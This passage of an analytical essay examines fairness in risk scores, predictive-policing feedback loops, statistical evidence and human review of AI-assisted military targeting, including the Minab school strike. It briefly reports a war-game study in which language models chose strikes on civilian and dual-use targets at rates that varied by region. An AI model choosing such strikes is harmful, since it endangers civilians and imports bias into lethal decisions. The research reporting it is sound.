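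Neither Hedden nor Hellman thinks that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but both allow that they can be evidence of unfairness. Hellman recommends making the tool more accurate, even if this means using race to decide which other facts to count. For example, unstable housing may predict rearrest better for white people than for Black people. Hedden suggests that the best remedy may lie outside the tool, for example in changing how officials act on the scores or in reducing the inequalities that produced the records.

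Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that helps to explain the disagreement. It requires that people who are alike in whatever justifies treating some worse than others have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If a person's risk justifies detention, people with equal risk should fare alike, which favours calibration. If the justification is what the person would actually do, people who would do no harm should fare alike, which favours equal false positive rates. Bail law mostly bases detention on risk, because nobody can know at the hearing what the defendant will do. Northpointe therefore has the stronger argument about bail, provided that the records behind the scores are sound.

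### Ewert v. Canada

A prison service can also fail to check whether its scores mean the same thing for different groups. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess, among other things, his risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used was accurate. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that its risk-assessment tools might not be valid for Indigenous prisoners, but had kept using them without research to confirm that they were. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The ruling requires the institution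 to investigate credible doubts about a tool, which is a more modest demand than equal error rates and probably easier to enforce.

### When patrols produce the data

If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will record more of its crime, and a tool trained on those records will rate its residents as riskier. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* points out that most models of reoffending use arrests both as an input and as the outcome they predict. A patrol guided by such a prediction may then add new arrests to the data. This feedback loop could make two groups' base rates differ more than their behaviour does.

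In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods, exposing Black residents to its patrols at about twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that patrols would uncover 20% more crime in the grid squares they visited, the algorithm predicted even more crime in the same neighbourhoods.

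*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) explains such feedback with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that neighbourhood and return the ball. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Suppose patrols find crime on 60% of days in the first of two neighbourhoods and 50% in the second. If patrols were proportional to crime, they would split about 55 to 45. But in the urn model, the first neighbourhood's share keeps growing until it gets nearly all the patrols, because the police only learn about crime where they patrol.

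As a remedy, the paper also proposes giving less weight to crimes that patrols discover in places they visit often. Crimes that residents report slow the feedback loop, since a burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but they do not eliminate it.

The Oakland study was a simulation, and PredPol said it did not use drug arrests. The main inputs to PredPol's algorithm were reported property crimes, which are less likely to create a runaway loop. Using data from the Los Angeles field trial, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of people arrested between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. Police made more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but no more than would be expected from the higher crime there.

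Two of those three researchers had founded PredPol. A more basic limit is that the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts who worked from the same crime records. If the analysts' maps were already unfair, the trial would have found no difference between them and an equally unfair algorithm. The trial was also too short to rule out a feedback loop that builds up over years. It is decent evidence that this algorithm did not make racial disparities in arrests noticeably worse than the existing practice did, but it did not test whether that practice was fair.

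### Skewed data in war

Armies collect data unevenly too. They fly more drones over districts where they already expect fighters, so a man there will appear in more records, with more apparent links to suspects, than a man who leads the same life elsewhere. If analysts treat those links as evidence and send drones back to the same districts, the urn model applies. An army may also receive few independent reports like those the police get from burglary victims. No public study has measured the size of such a loop in a targeting system.

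The Gospel's training data had a different problem. The Jewish Institute's review found that it lacked examples of rejected targets, which are the most useful negative examples because they resemble real targets closely enough to have been mistaken for them at first. A clinic with a generator and traffic all night, for instance, might look like a command post.

Random buildings are a poor substitute for confirmed non-targets. Most look nothing like a command post, so a model can reject them easily and appear to have a very low false positive rate while still mistaking many clinics for command posts. The NSA's test of SKYNET on 100,000 random phones had this weakness, since few of their owners would have travelled like a courier. An army that does not record which people and buildings it has cleared also cannot audit its errors. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets wrongly flagged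 as targets, so without those records the army cannot calculate it for clinics, for one district or for any other group.

Language models could bring in bias from outside the war. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three general-purpose models play out an air conflict between six invented countries. The scenario was the same each time except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each model played 10 games per region, for a total of 90 across the three models, and chose from a fixed list of actions that included strikes on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations.

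Location made no detectable difference to strikes on civilian targets, but it affected dual-use strikes for two of the models. Gemini 2.5 chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Llama 3.1 chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed no significant difference after Drinkall corrected for the number of comparisons.

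With only 10 games in each cell, these results are suggestive at best. The choice of model mattered more than the region. Llama struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. All three models are now old, and none had been adapted for military use. The design is still worth copying, because changing one word in a scenario is an easy way to test for regional bias and does not require knowing the right answer.

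### Which groups to compare in war

American critics compared Black and white defendants because of the country's history and because COMPAS scored both. A targeting tool usually screens only the other side's population, so a table like ProPublica's would have no data for the army's own citizens. One can still ask whether commanders would accept the same false positive rate if the tool screened their own towns, but that question is about where they set the threshold, not whether the tool works equally well for different people.

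The principle of Loi and colleagues suggests that a better measure is each civilian's chance of being wrongly flagged. Under the law of war, attacking a person is justified if he is a fighter or is taking a direct part in the fighting, and civilians who do neither are alike in that respect. False negative rates matter much less for fairness here, because a fighter on the list has no complaint that the tool missed another fighter, although the people whom that other fighter attacks do.

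Chouldechova's formula shows how much a civilian's risk of being wrongly listed could differ between districts. Suppose that 6% of the people in one district are fighters and 1% in another, and that in both the tool finds 70% of the fighters and 90% of the people it lists are fighters. For every 100,000 residents, it would wrongly list about 467 civilians in the first district and 78 in the second. A civilian in the first district is about six times as likely to be listed, only because more of his neighbours are fighters. To reduce his risk to the level in the second district without missing more fighters, the army would need a list for the first district on which about 98% of the people were fighters.

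An army can try to do that, unlike a bail judge, because analysts can look again before anyone attacks. Unequal risk between districts is therefore a reason to check flags more carefully where fighters are common, even though flags there are no less reliable than elsewhere.

Districts may be the wrong groups to compare. Age and sex probably matter, since young men are more likely both to be fighters and to look like them in the data. Occupation probably matters too. Journalists, taxi drivers and aid workers travel widely and talk to many people, as the Al Jazeera bureau chief on SKYNET's list did, and a citywide average would hide a very high error rate among them. Religion or ethnicity could matter most in a civil war. An auditor would need to choose the groups before seeing the results, since almost any tool could pass if the population is divided one way and fail if it is divided another.

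Equality would also not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how a person fares relative to others, from non-comparative ones. An army could equalize the two districts by wrongly listing six times as many civilians in the second, which would remove the comparative complaint but help nobody. A civilian's main claim, that the army should not attack him at all, does not depend on what happens to civilians elsewhere.

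## Judging one person by statistics about others

A tool with equal error rates for every group would still judge each person by what other people did. The Public Safety Assessment gives Daniel, the invented shoplifter, two points for being 22 because police have so often rearrested other people of that age. Some critics think this is wrong in itself. They argue:

1. The state may punish or attack a person only for something he has done or for what he is.
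2. A risk score summarises how other people who resemble him behaved.
3. Their behaviour is neither something he did nor a fact about what he is.
4. A score is therefore the wrong kind of ground for punishing or attacking him, even if it is accurate.

The objection is that a person should be judged by what he has done or what he is, not by statistics about other people, even if they are accurate. What he is matters in war, where an enemy may lawfully attack a sleeping soldier. A better tool might answer complaints about errors and bias, but not this objection. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021) points out that however well developers clean up the data, a score remains the frequency of some outcome among similar people in a database.

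### The prison yard and the gatecrashers

Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about whether to judge one person by statistics about others long before courts had software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Legal Probabilism* describes two of their standard cases. In the first, which Charles Nesson published in 1979, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. Nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. If prosecutors charge a prisoner at random, the probability that he is guilty is 99%. Most people think a court should not convict him, even though 99% ought to be beyond reasonable doubt.

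In the second case, from Jonathan Cohen in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them have paid. The organisers issued no tickets and have no witnesses. They sue one spectator, who is 50.1% likely not to have paid, and a civil court requires only "more likely than not". But if this evidence were enough against him, it would be enough against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

People are uncomfortable with statistical evidence even when it is as likely to be right as evidence they accept, so low probability cannot explain the discomfort. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two lawsuits over an accident with a bus. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area.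 Courts typically accept the witness's testimony but reject the market share as proof, although the chance of a mistake is 30% in both cases.

An American court faced a real case of this kind in the 1990s. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the country eight times, but officials had seized only the last load. The sentencing judge estimated the total by multiplying that load by eight. After an appeal, prosecutors brought statistics on what other smugglers arrested at the same airport had carried. As Jorgensen recounts, the appeals court rejected these too, because they concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi. Nobody doubted his guilt, so the discomfort with using statistics about other people extends to sentencing as well as the verdict.

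### What the statistics lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal connection. In her main example, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She could not see its colour, but six of the ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. Thomson describes three kinds of evidence that would connect Red Cab to the accident:

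- A witness says that the cab looked red. The cab's being red would explain why it looked red to him.
- Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain the accident.
- A red cab crashed into a parked car four blocks further on, with a driver who seemed drunk. His drunkenness would explain both events.

The share of red cabs in town has no such connection with the accident. Similarly, the count of 99 in the prison yard applies equally to all the prisoners, and nothing that distinguishes the accused man from the others helps explain it.

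Thomson argues that causal evidence makes a correct conviction less a matter of luck. If a jury convicts a man on a 95% probability alone and he turns out to be guilty, the jury was lucky, whereas if he is guilty and a witness saw him do it, his guilt is the reason the jury has the evidence. She admits that it is very hard to say why this difference should matter so much. She does not claim that causal evidence makes guilt more probable, since a witness can be less reliable than a statistic.

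Enoch and his co-authors replace causation with a test they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost would believe the same if it had won, but someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper would not. A verdict against the accused prisoner fails the test because the court would have had the same evidence if he had been the one who stood aside.

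But they do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. In one, courts convict only on sensitive evidence, while in the other, courts also accept bare statistics and convict fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they argue, would be a kind of fetishism. Their argument directly challenges the words "even if it is accurate" in the objection.

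Enoch and Spectre distrust statistical evidence because of the incentives it creates. Suppose that 98% of the people in a stadium got in without paying, and courts will convict anyone there on that figure alone. A man at the gate knows he will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no legal incentive to pay. He would have a reason to obey the law if the evidence depended on what he did. Michael Pardo has argued that the law needs a different property, called safety, and Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

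The argument about incentives distinguishes between the factors in a bail score better than a general complaint about statistics does. Daniel will be 22 whatever he decides, so the points for his age give him no reason to behave well, whereas the points for a missed hearing give him a reason to turn up, at least if he knows about them. Points for past convictions fall between the two, because they discourage a first offence, but someone who already has a long record can do little to change it.

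### Jorgensen's three conditions

Jorgensen draws a similar distinction from a different starting point. She considers several readings of the "right to be treated as an individual" and rejects the most literal one, a right to personalised treatment, because a tool with a hundred variables is already highly personalised. In her view, the right is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. Other people's crimes do not weaken a person's claim against extra suspicion or punishment, even if he resembles those people.

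Jorgensen's account permits statistical prediction in principle, but each factor must meet three conditions. People must be able to control it deliberately. They must be able to know that it counts. If using it imposes burdens they cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh the burdens. Age, sex and race fail the first condition. Jorgensen also excludes neighbourhood, income, education and having acquaintances with arrest records, because a person has little real chance of escaping them and they often reflect earlier injustice.

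She concludes that the most common uses of scores, for bail and street crime, are mostly unacceptable. Fraud and wage theft are better candidates because one offence can have many victims and the suspects are usually well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them.

The control condition would rule out age, which, along with the number of earlier convictions, was one of only two factors in the simple formula that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Jorgensen concedes that a tool limited to acceptable factors may predict too poorly to be worth using. Leaving age out can also burden older people. If young people with a given record are riskier than older ones, a tool that ignores age will overstate the risk of a 50-year-old man, and he can't control that either. He could fairly object to staying in jail so that a 22-year-old isn't scored on age.

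### Two replies

The first reply is that all evidence relies on generalisations. When a court believes a witness, it relies on how often people see correctly in similar conditions. A fingerprint or a description of a face also puts the accused in a class with others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some American appeals courts have upheld convictions that rested on a DNA match from a database search and a statistic on how rare the profile is.

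Thomson accepts that trust in a witness may ultimately rest on statistics, but she replies that these statistics support a causal claim about the case at hand: the cab looked red to the witness because it was red. Statistics can also support such a claim directly. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. DNA evidence also seems to do this, because an innocent man's profile would most probably not have matched.

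The reply therefore refutes the general claim that facts about other people are never a proper ground for judging someone. It does not justify relying on the count in the prison yard, and most of a bail score is closer to that count than to a DNA match. It is also unclear which count to use. Someone can belong to a group with a high rate of lung cancer because he smokes and to one with a low rate because he exercises. A defendant likewise belongs to many groups with different rearrest rates, and the developers chose which ones to use.

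The second reply is that judges already make predictions. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, describes criminal law as full of them, from whether a defendant will flee before trial to how a prisoner will fare after release. A judge who thinks that young men with drug charges tend to get into trouble is, like the software, judging Daniel by other people, but from fewer cases and without writing down the rule.

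This is a good answer to people who object to scores but not to judges' hunches, but it doesn't answer those who object to both. Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that punishing people on predictions is incompatible with negative retributivism, the theory that the state may punish only the guilty and no more than they deserve. On that view, the long history of judges predicting crime at sentencing is a reason to end the practice rather than give them better tools.

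### Bail and punishment

One objection to using statistics about others in sentencing is that punishment expresses blame, and nobody deserves blame for what others did. Bail is different because detention before trial is not supposed to be punishment. The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), when it upheld the pretrial detention of dangerous defendants as regulation rather than punishment. If the legal question is what a defendant will do, a forecast is at least an answer to it, and the objection's premise about punishment does not straightforwardly apply.

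Predictions also have to rely largely on evidence that fails the sensitivity test, because nothing that exists on the day of a bail hearing depends on whether the defendant will commit a burglary next month. The best evidence is of Thomson's third kind, where one cause explains both the evidence and the later event. If a man threatens his wife from the police station, his intention explains the threat and may well lead to an attack. The threat is evidence about him in a way that his age is not, but most defendants make no threats.

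In another respect, bail is harder to defend. The philosopher Antony Duff, whom Jorgensen quotes, thinks respect for a person's autonomy requires the state to presume him harmless until his own criminal conduct shows otherwise. A defendant awaiting trial still has the full protection that a convicted burglar has partly lost. Jail also feels much the same whether a court calls it regulation or punishment, and someone can lose his job after a few weeks there.

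The objection to blaming people for others' conduct is weaker at bail than at sentencing, but the objection to imprisoning them without a conviction is stronger. Both are much weaker if a high score leads only to a text message about the next hearing. Jorgensen warns that using low scores to release people sooner first helps defendants who show no signs of poverty, and that public pressure for reform may fade once only the poorest remain in jail.

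### Starr on traits a defendant cannot change

In an influential 2014 *Stanford Law Review* article criticizing sentencing scores, the legal scholar Sonja Starr argues that courts may not lengthen a sentence because of a defendant's sex, poverty or family background, even if these traits predict reoffending. Part of her argument is constitutional. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma cited figures to defend a higher drinking age for men, showing that police arrested about 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. The Supreme Court struck the law down anyway. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), it refused to treat a man's poverty as evidence that he was likely to commit crimes.

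Starr also thinks that the tools predict the wrong thing. A judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how much a longer sentence would reduce it, but a score estimates only how likely the defendant is to reoffend. A young man may be high-risk, for example, and also likely to leave prison more prone to crime than when he entered.

In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, raised similar concerns about scores that used education, socioeconomic background and neighbourhood. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, lists factors that can still raise a score, including financial stress, parental neglect, experiences of domestic violence and the criminality of relatives. She argues that such tools may treat people as predestined to offend. A judge would normally blame a defendant less because of parental neglect or youth, but both count against him in a risk score.

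Defenders reply that ignoring these traits makes scores less accurate and can be unfair too. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. Wisconsin's highest court accepted this reasoning in the Loomis case. It is a reasonable argument for lowering women's scores, but on a single scale that has the same effect as raising men's, and it is much harder to justify keeping a man in prison for another year because other men reoffend.

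### Membership in war

The first premise changes in war because an attack is not a punishment. The law of war lets a force attack members of an enemy armed group because they belong to it, without proof of anything they did. States disagree about who belongs. Guidance the ICRC published in 2009 counts only people whose continuous function is to fight, while the United States takes a broader view. Under either view, evidence of membership is relevant even if it is only a pattern.

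In wars between regular armies, a uniform usually identifies a person as a combatant. Deeks notes in *Predicting Enemies* that the United States has mostly fought groups such as al-Qaeda, whose members are much harder to identify. She expects machine learning to help armies infer from a person's activities whether he belongs to such a group.

A court could not convict all 100 prisoners in the prison-yard case on the ground that only one was innocent, but an attack on a camp holding 99 fighters and one captive civilian could be lawful, even though it would kill the civilian, if it met the rule of proportionality. The law is different if the same 100 men live in separate houses across a city, because the First Additional Protocol forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. The army then has to decide about each man individually, and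 a list that is 99% correct does not show which one is the civilian.

If an army flags most young men in a district because of where they live and whom they know, those men have less incentive to stay out of an armed group, because staying out does little to keep them safe.

In "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, American drones attacked people whose names the operators did not know but whose behaviour matched a pattern, or signature, that officials associated with militants. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials joked about the CIA's standards, saying it mistook "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp.

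In a 2013 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller found that only some of the reported signatures met the rule of distinction. Handling explosives could be enough to make someone a lawful target, but being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity could not.

Thomson's account helps to explain why. A plan to attack someone would explain why a group of men is loading explosives into a truck. It would not explain why a man is 25 and lives in a particular valley, which is also true of his peaceful neighbours. The hard cases lie between these two. In March 2011 a strike at Datta Khel in Pakistan killed about 40 people. Local people said the gathering was a meeting to settle a dispute over a chromite mine, while American officials said the dead were militants. Armed men coming from several villages to meet local leaders could be evidence of either, especially where many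 men carry guns.

A fighter has to talk to other fighters, so membership would explain why a man often calls a known commander. That makes his calls better evidence than his age. But a brother or a journalist may call the same commander, and the commander may call a man who never sought contact with him. The Al Jazeera bureau chief whom SKYNET ranked highly would have had much the same contacts without being a member, so the inference was not sensitive to whether he was one. Deeks describes the NSA's program as a way to find people close to al-Qaeda who might have useful intelligence. Contacts may be ample reason to watch such a person or listen to his calls. To justify killing him, analysts would need to rule out the innocent explanations, which usually takes evidence from outside the phone records.

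Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law of war requires a qualitative judgement about whether someone is a lawful target, and that armies are replacing this judgement with statistical inference. It calls on states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted safeguards. The argument is convincing against attacks that rest on a score alone, but less so as a reason to keep analysts from seeing statistical patterns at all, since they looked for the same patterns before they had the software.

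### The European ban

The European Union has written a version of the objection into law. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act bans selling or using a system that predicts crime *solely* from profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble links the ban to the presumption of innocence and says that people should always be judged on their actual behaviour. Its examples of personal characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

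One exception covers software that supports a human assessment already based on facts about a crime. It would apply to detectives who have a suspect's fingerprints from a burglary and use software to analyse the evidence against him. The preamble also exempts tools that do not profile individuals, such as software that looks for company fraud in suspicious transactions or helps customs officers find drugs along known trafficking routes. The first of these is close to the use that Jorgensen finds most defensible.

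The reach of the ban depends heavily on the word "solely". In non-binding guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of police predicting terrorism from only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, which would be illegal. Few real tools are that crude. Chicago's list used arrests and shooting injuries as well as age, and a police force could argue that an arrest record is more than a profile. It would find it harder to claim the exception, because the list did not start from a particular crime. Courts' reoffending scores will probably escape the ban because they draw on convictions, not just a profile. Fair Trials, which campaigns for defendants' rights, had wanted a complete ban on predictive policing.

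Since August 2025, a company that breaks the ban has faced a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, including police forces, the most likely users. No regulator or court appears to have published a decision enforcing the ban, so it is still unclear how much evidence about a person's own conduct a tool must use before its prediction no longer rests "solely" on a profile. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

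## When human approval counts as judgement

Armies and courts both tend to answer complaints about errors, bias and statistics by saying that a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. An analyst can look again at a man on a list, and a judge can depart from Daniel's score. How good this answer is depends on what the reviewer does. Someone who clicks "approve" may have weighed the case or simply accepted the software's conclusion, and the log records the same click either way.

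### Four conditions

A hypothetical officer reviews a target proposed by software. Her screen shows a dot on a map, the label "naval facility" and two buttons, and she has 40 more targets to review before her shift ends. The label comes from the same database that the software used to propose the target. To reject it, she has to enter a reason, but nothing on the screen gives her one. Although there is a human in the loop, she would also approve a strike on a school that the database had mislabelled as a naval facility.

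For her approval to be a judgement about the target, she needs:

- time to look for signs that the recommendation is wrong;
- independent information, meaning evidence that comes neither from the tool nor from the records it used;
- competence, which includes knowing what the tool does not check;
- real freedom to refuse, so that a refusal stops the action until someone has looked again and does not damage her career.

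An officer who can read only the tool's own record will approve the same mistakes however much time she has. Even an officer with excellent imagery will stop objecting if her commander overrules every objection.

Witnesses warned the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI shapes, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The testimony dealt with reviewers' time, information and training, and their power to challenge a recommendation. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists accountability and civilian protection among the concerns.

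A simple way to check all four conditions together is to ask what the reviewer would have done if the recommendation had been wrong. This applies the sensitivity test of Enoch and his co-authors to an official instead of a piece of evidence. A reviewer can pass the test without being infallible, since a careful person with good evidence can still make a mistake. A high approval rate doesn't show that she fails it, because if 98 of 100 recommendations are right, a conscientious reviewer will approve about 98.

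An institution can measure this by slipping known errors into the queue, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto the screens of X-ray operators. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, the share that are wrong and still get through is:

*e*(1 − *c*)

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, the errors she misses make up 1% of all recommendations. If she checks each target only against the record that caused the mistake, her catch rate *c* is close to zero and almost the full 5% get through, no matter how many people sign.

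### The time budget

The table shows how much work it takes to review 1,000 targets at different speeds. That number is roughly the American total for the first day of the Iran war. The last speed is the one that one Israeli officer reported for reviewing Lavender's names.

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 2,000 | 250 |
| Five minutes | 83 | about 10 |
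| 20 seconds | under 6 | less than 1 |

A reviewer with five minutes can read a summary and look at an image, while one with two hours can also compare images from different years, search for the address online and call a colleague who knows the area.

Twenty-five people could do the 2,000 hours of work in ten working days. An army that plans an opening attack weeks ahead has time for that, at least for buildings, which do not move. It doesn't have two hours to spend on a mobile missile launcher. The shortage of time therefore results partly from choices about how many targets to attack and how soon.

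Palantir's claims about Maven imply much less time per target. Its technology chief said in March that one person had planned 2,000 targets in two weeks. If that is true, that person, working normal hours, had about two and a half minutes per target, including any checking.

A commander could also divide the review time unevenly. If 900 targets get five minutes each and 100 doubtful ones get two hours each, the total is 275 hours. This works only if someone can tell which 100 are doubtful, and a target with a label that is old but rated high-confidence seems to need only five minutes.

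### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, while it was in session. The fullest account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, so outsiders cannot yet check it against documents.

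Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April. The prosecutor listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The news outlet Drop Site interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers and also counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (Pfeiffer, 2026). Iranian media have published higher figures, with 168 in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) and more than 170 in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*. Mehr describes most of the dead as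 schoolgirls, but the prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls.

The mistake began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, satellite images showed new walls and entrances separating it from the base. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American target database still listed the site as a military facility.

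In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them in a system that was not connected to that database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times over the years, but no one corrected the entry.

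In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets. Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, including assessing how each target served the operation's goals. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

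Some of the staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often develop their own understanding of what the software does.

Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site either. The cuts had left Central Command's team with one person, and commanders had also decided not to involve it in the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

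### Which conditions failed

Time was short, but the lack of independent information seems to have mattered more. Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people usually review targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images from different dates. A reviewer with only the outdated record would have had little reason to request the comparison that could have made her doubt the target.

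The information was available in the 2019 note, in commercial satellite images and on the internet, and Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. Two more hours would have helped a reviewer only if they had used the time to look outside the database rather than reread the entry.

Competence was also a problem, since staff who expect a warning that the software cannot give will be reassured when none appears. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

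Least is known about the freedom to refuse. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) cites CNN as reporting that the command disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date and went ahead. If so, those in charge received independent information and did not act on it, which would be a worse failure than a note lost in an unconnected system. The account is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the warning concerned this building or the target list in general.

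By the four conditions, the approvals at Minab look much more like signatures than judgements, at least on whether the building was still military. Commanders may well have judged carefully whether striking a naval base would help to paralyse Iran's forces, but the base was no longer there.

### The inquiries

By early March, a preliminary American inquiry had found that the United States was probably responsible for the strike on the school in Iran. The administration has not publicly accepted this, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that a full investigation began the same month and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. A separate review of the intelligence was still unfinished in July.

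The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran was the first to reach a public conclusion. The Los Angeles Times reports that the mission found American forces had not taken every feasible step to confirm what they were attacking, and called this worse than negligence. The mission also saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The finding about feasible steps applies the rule of precautions in attack, which a person's approval does not satisfy if the person had no way to check the target.

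Officials say the Pentagon's own report has been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff it would not be published until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. By late November there was still no sign of its release. A House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it. Three Democratic senators have also asked inspectors general to examine AI's part in the strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

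### The dispute over the cause

Officials involved in the internal inquiry list overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, haste and the cuts to civilian protection. The former officers who spoke to Albergotti blamed the thousands of analysts who had built the target lists over decades and had either missed the school or failed to record it. They thought software that compared images or searched the internet would probably have caught the error. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

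These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The false classification was a human error from long before Maven, and nobody claims that an algorithm mistook the school for a base. The officials complain that Maven then carried the false entry onto the list for the first day, and that staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. The former officers also spoke in March, months before the details about Central Command's staff came out.

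It is harder to say whether the school would still be standing if the staff had worked without Maven. Slower work would have given someone more chances to compare the images. But analysts had already reviewed the building more than once without correcting the database, so the slower method had failed too. A smaller attack might have left the site off the first day's list, but that would have helped only if someone had later noticed the error.

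After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible and that much of what staff had expected from Maven was reasonable. It does not prove that the earlier version was defective, since the contract may never have called for the check.

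### Anthropic's red line

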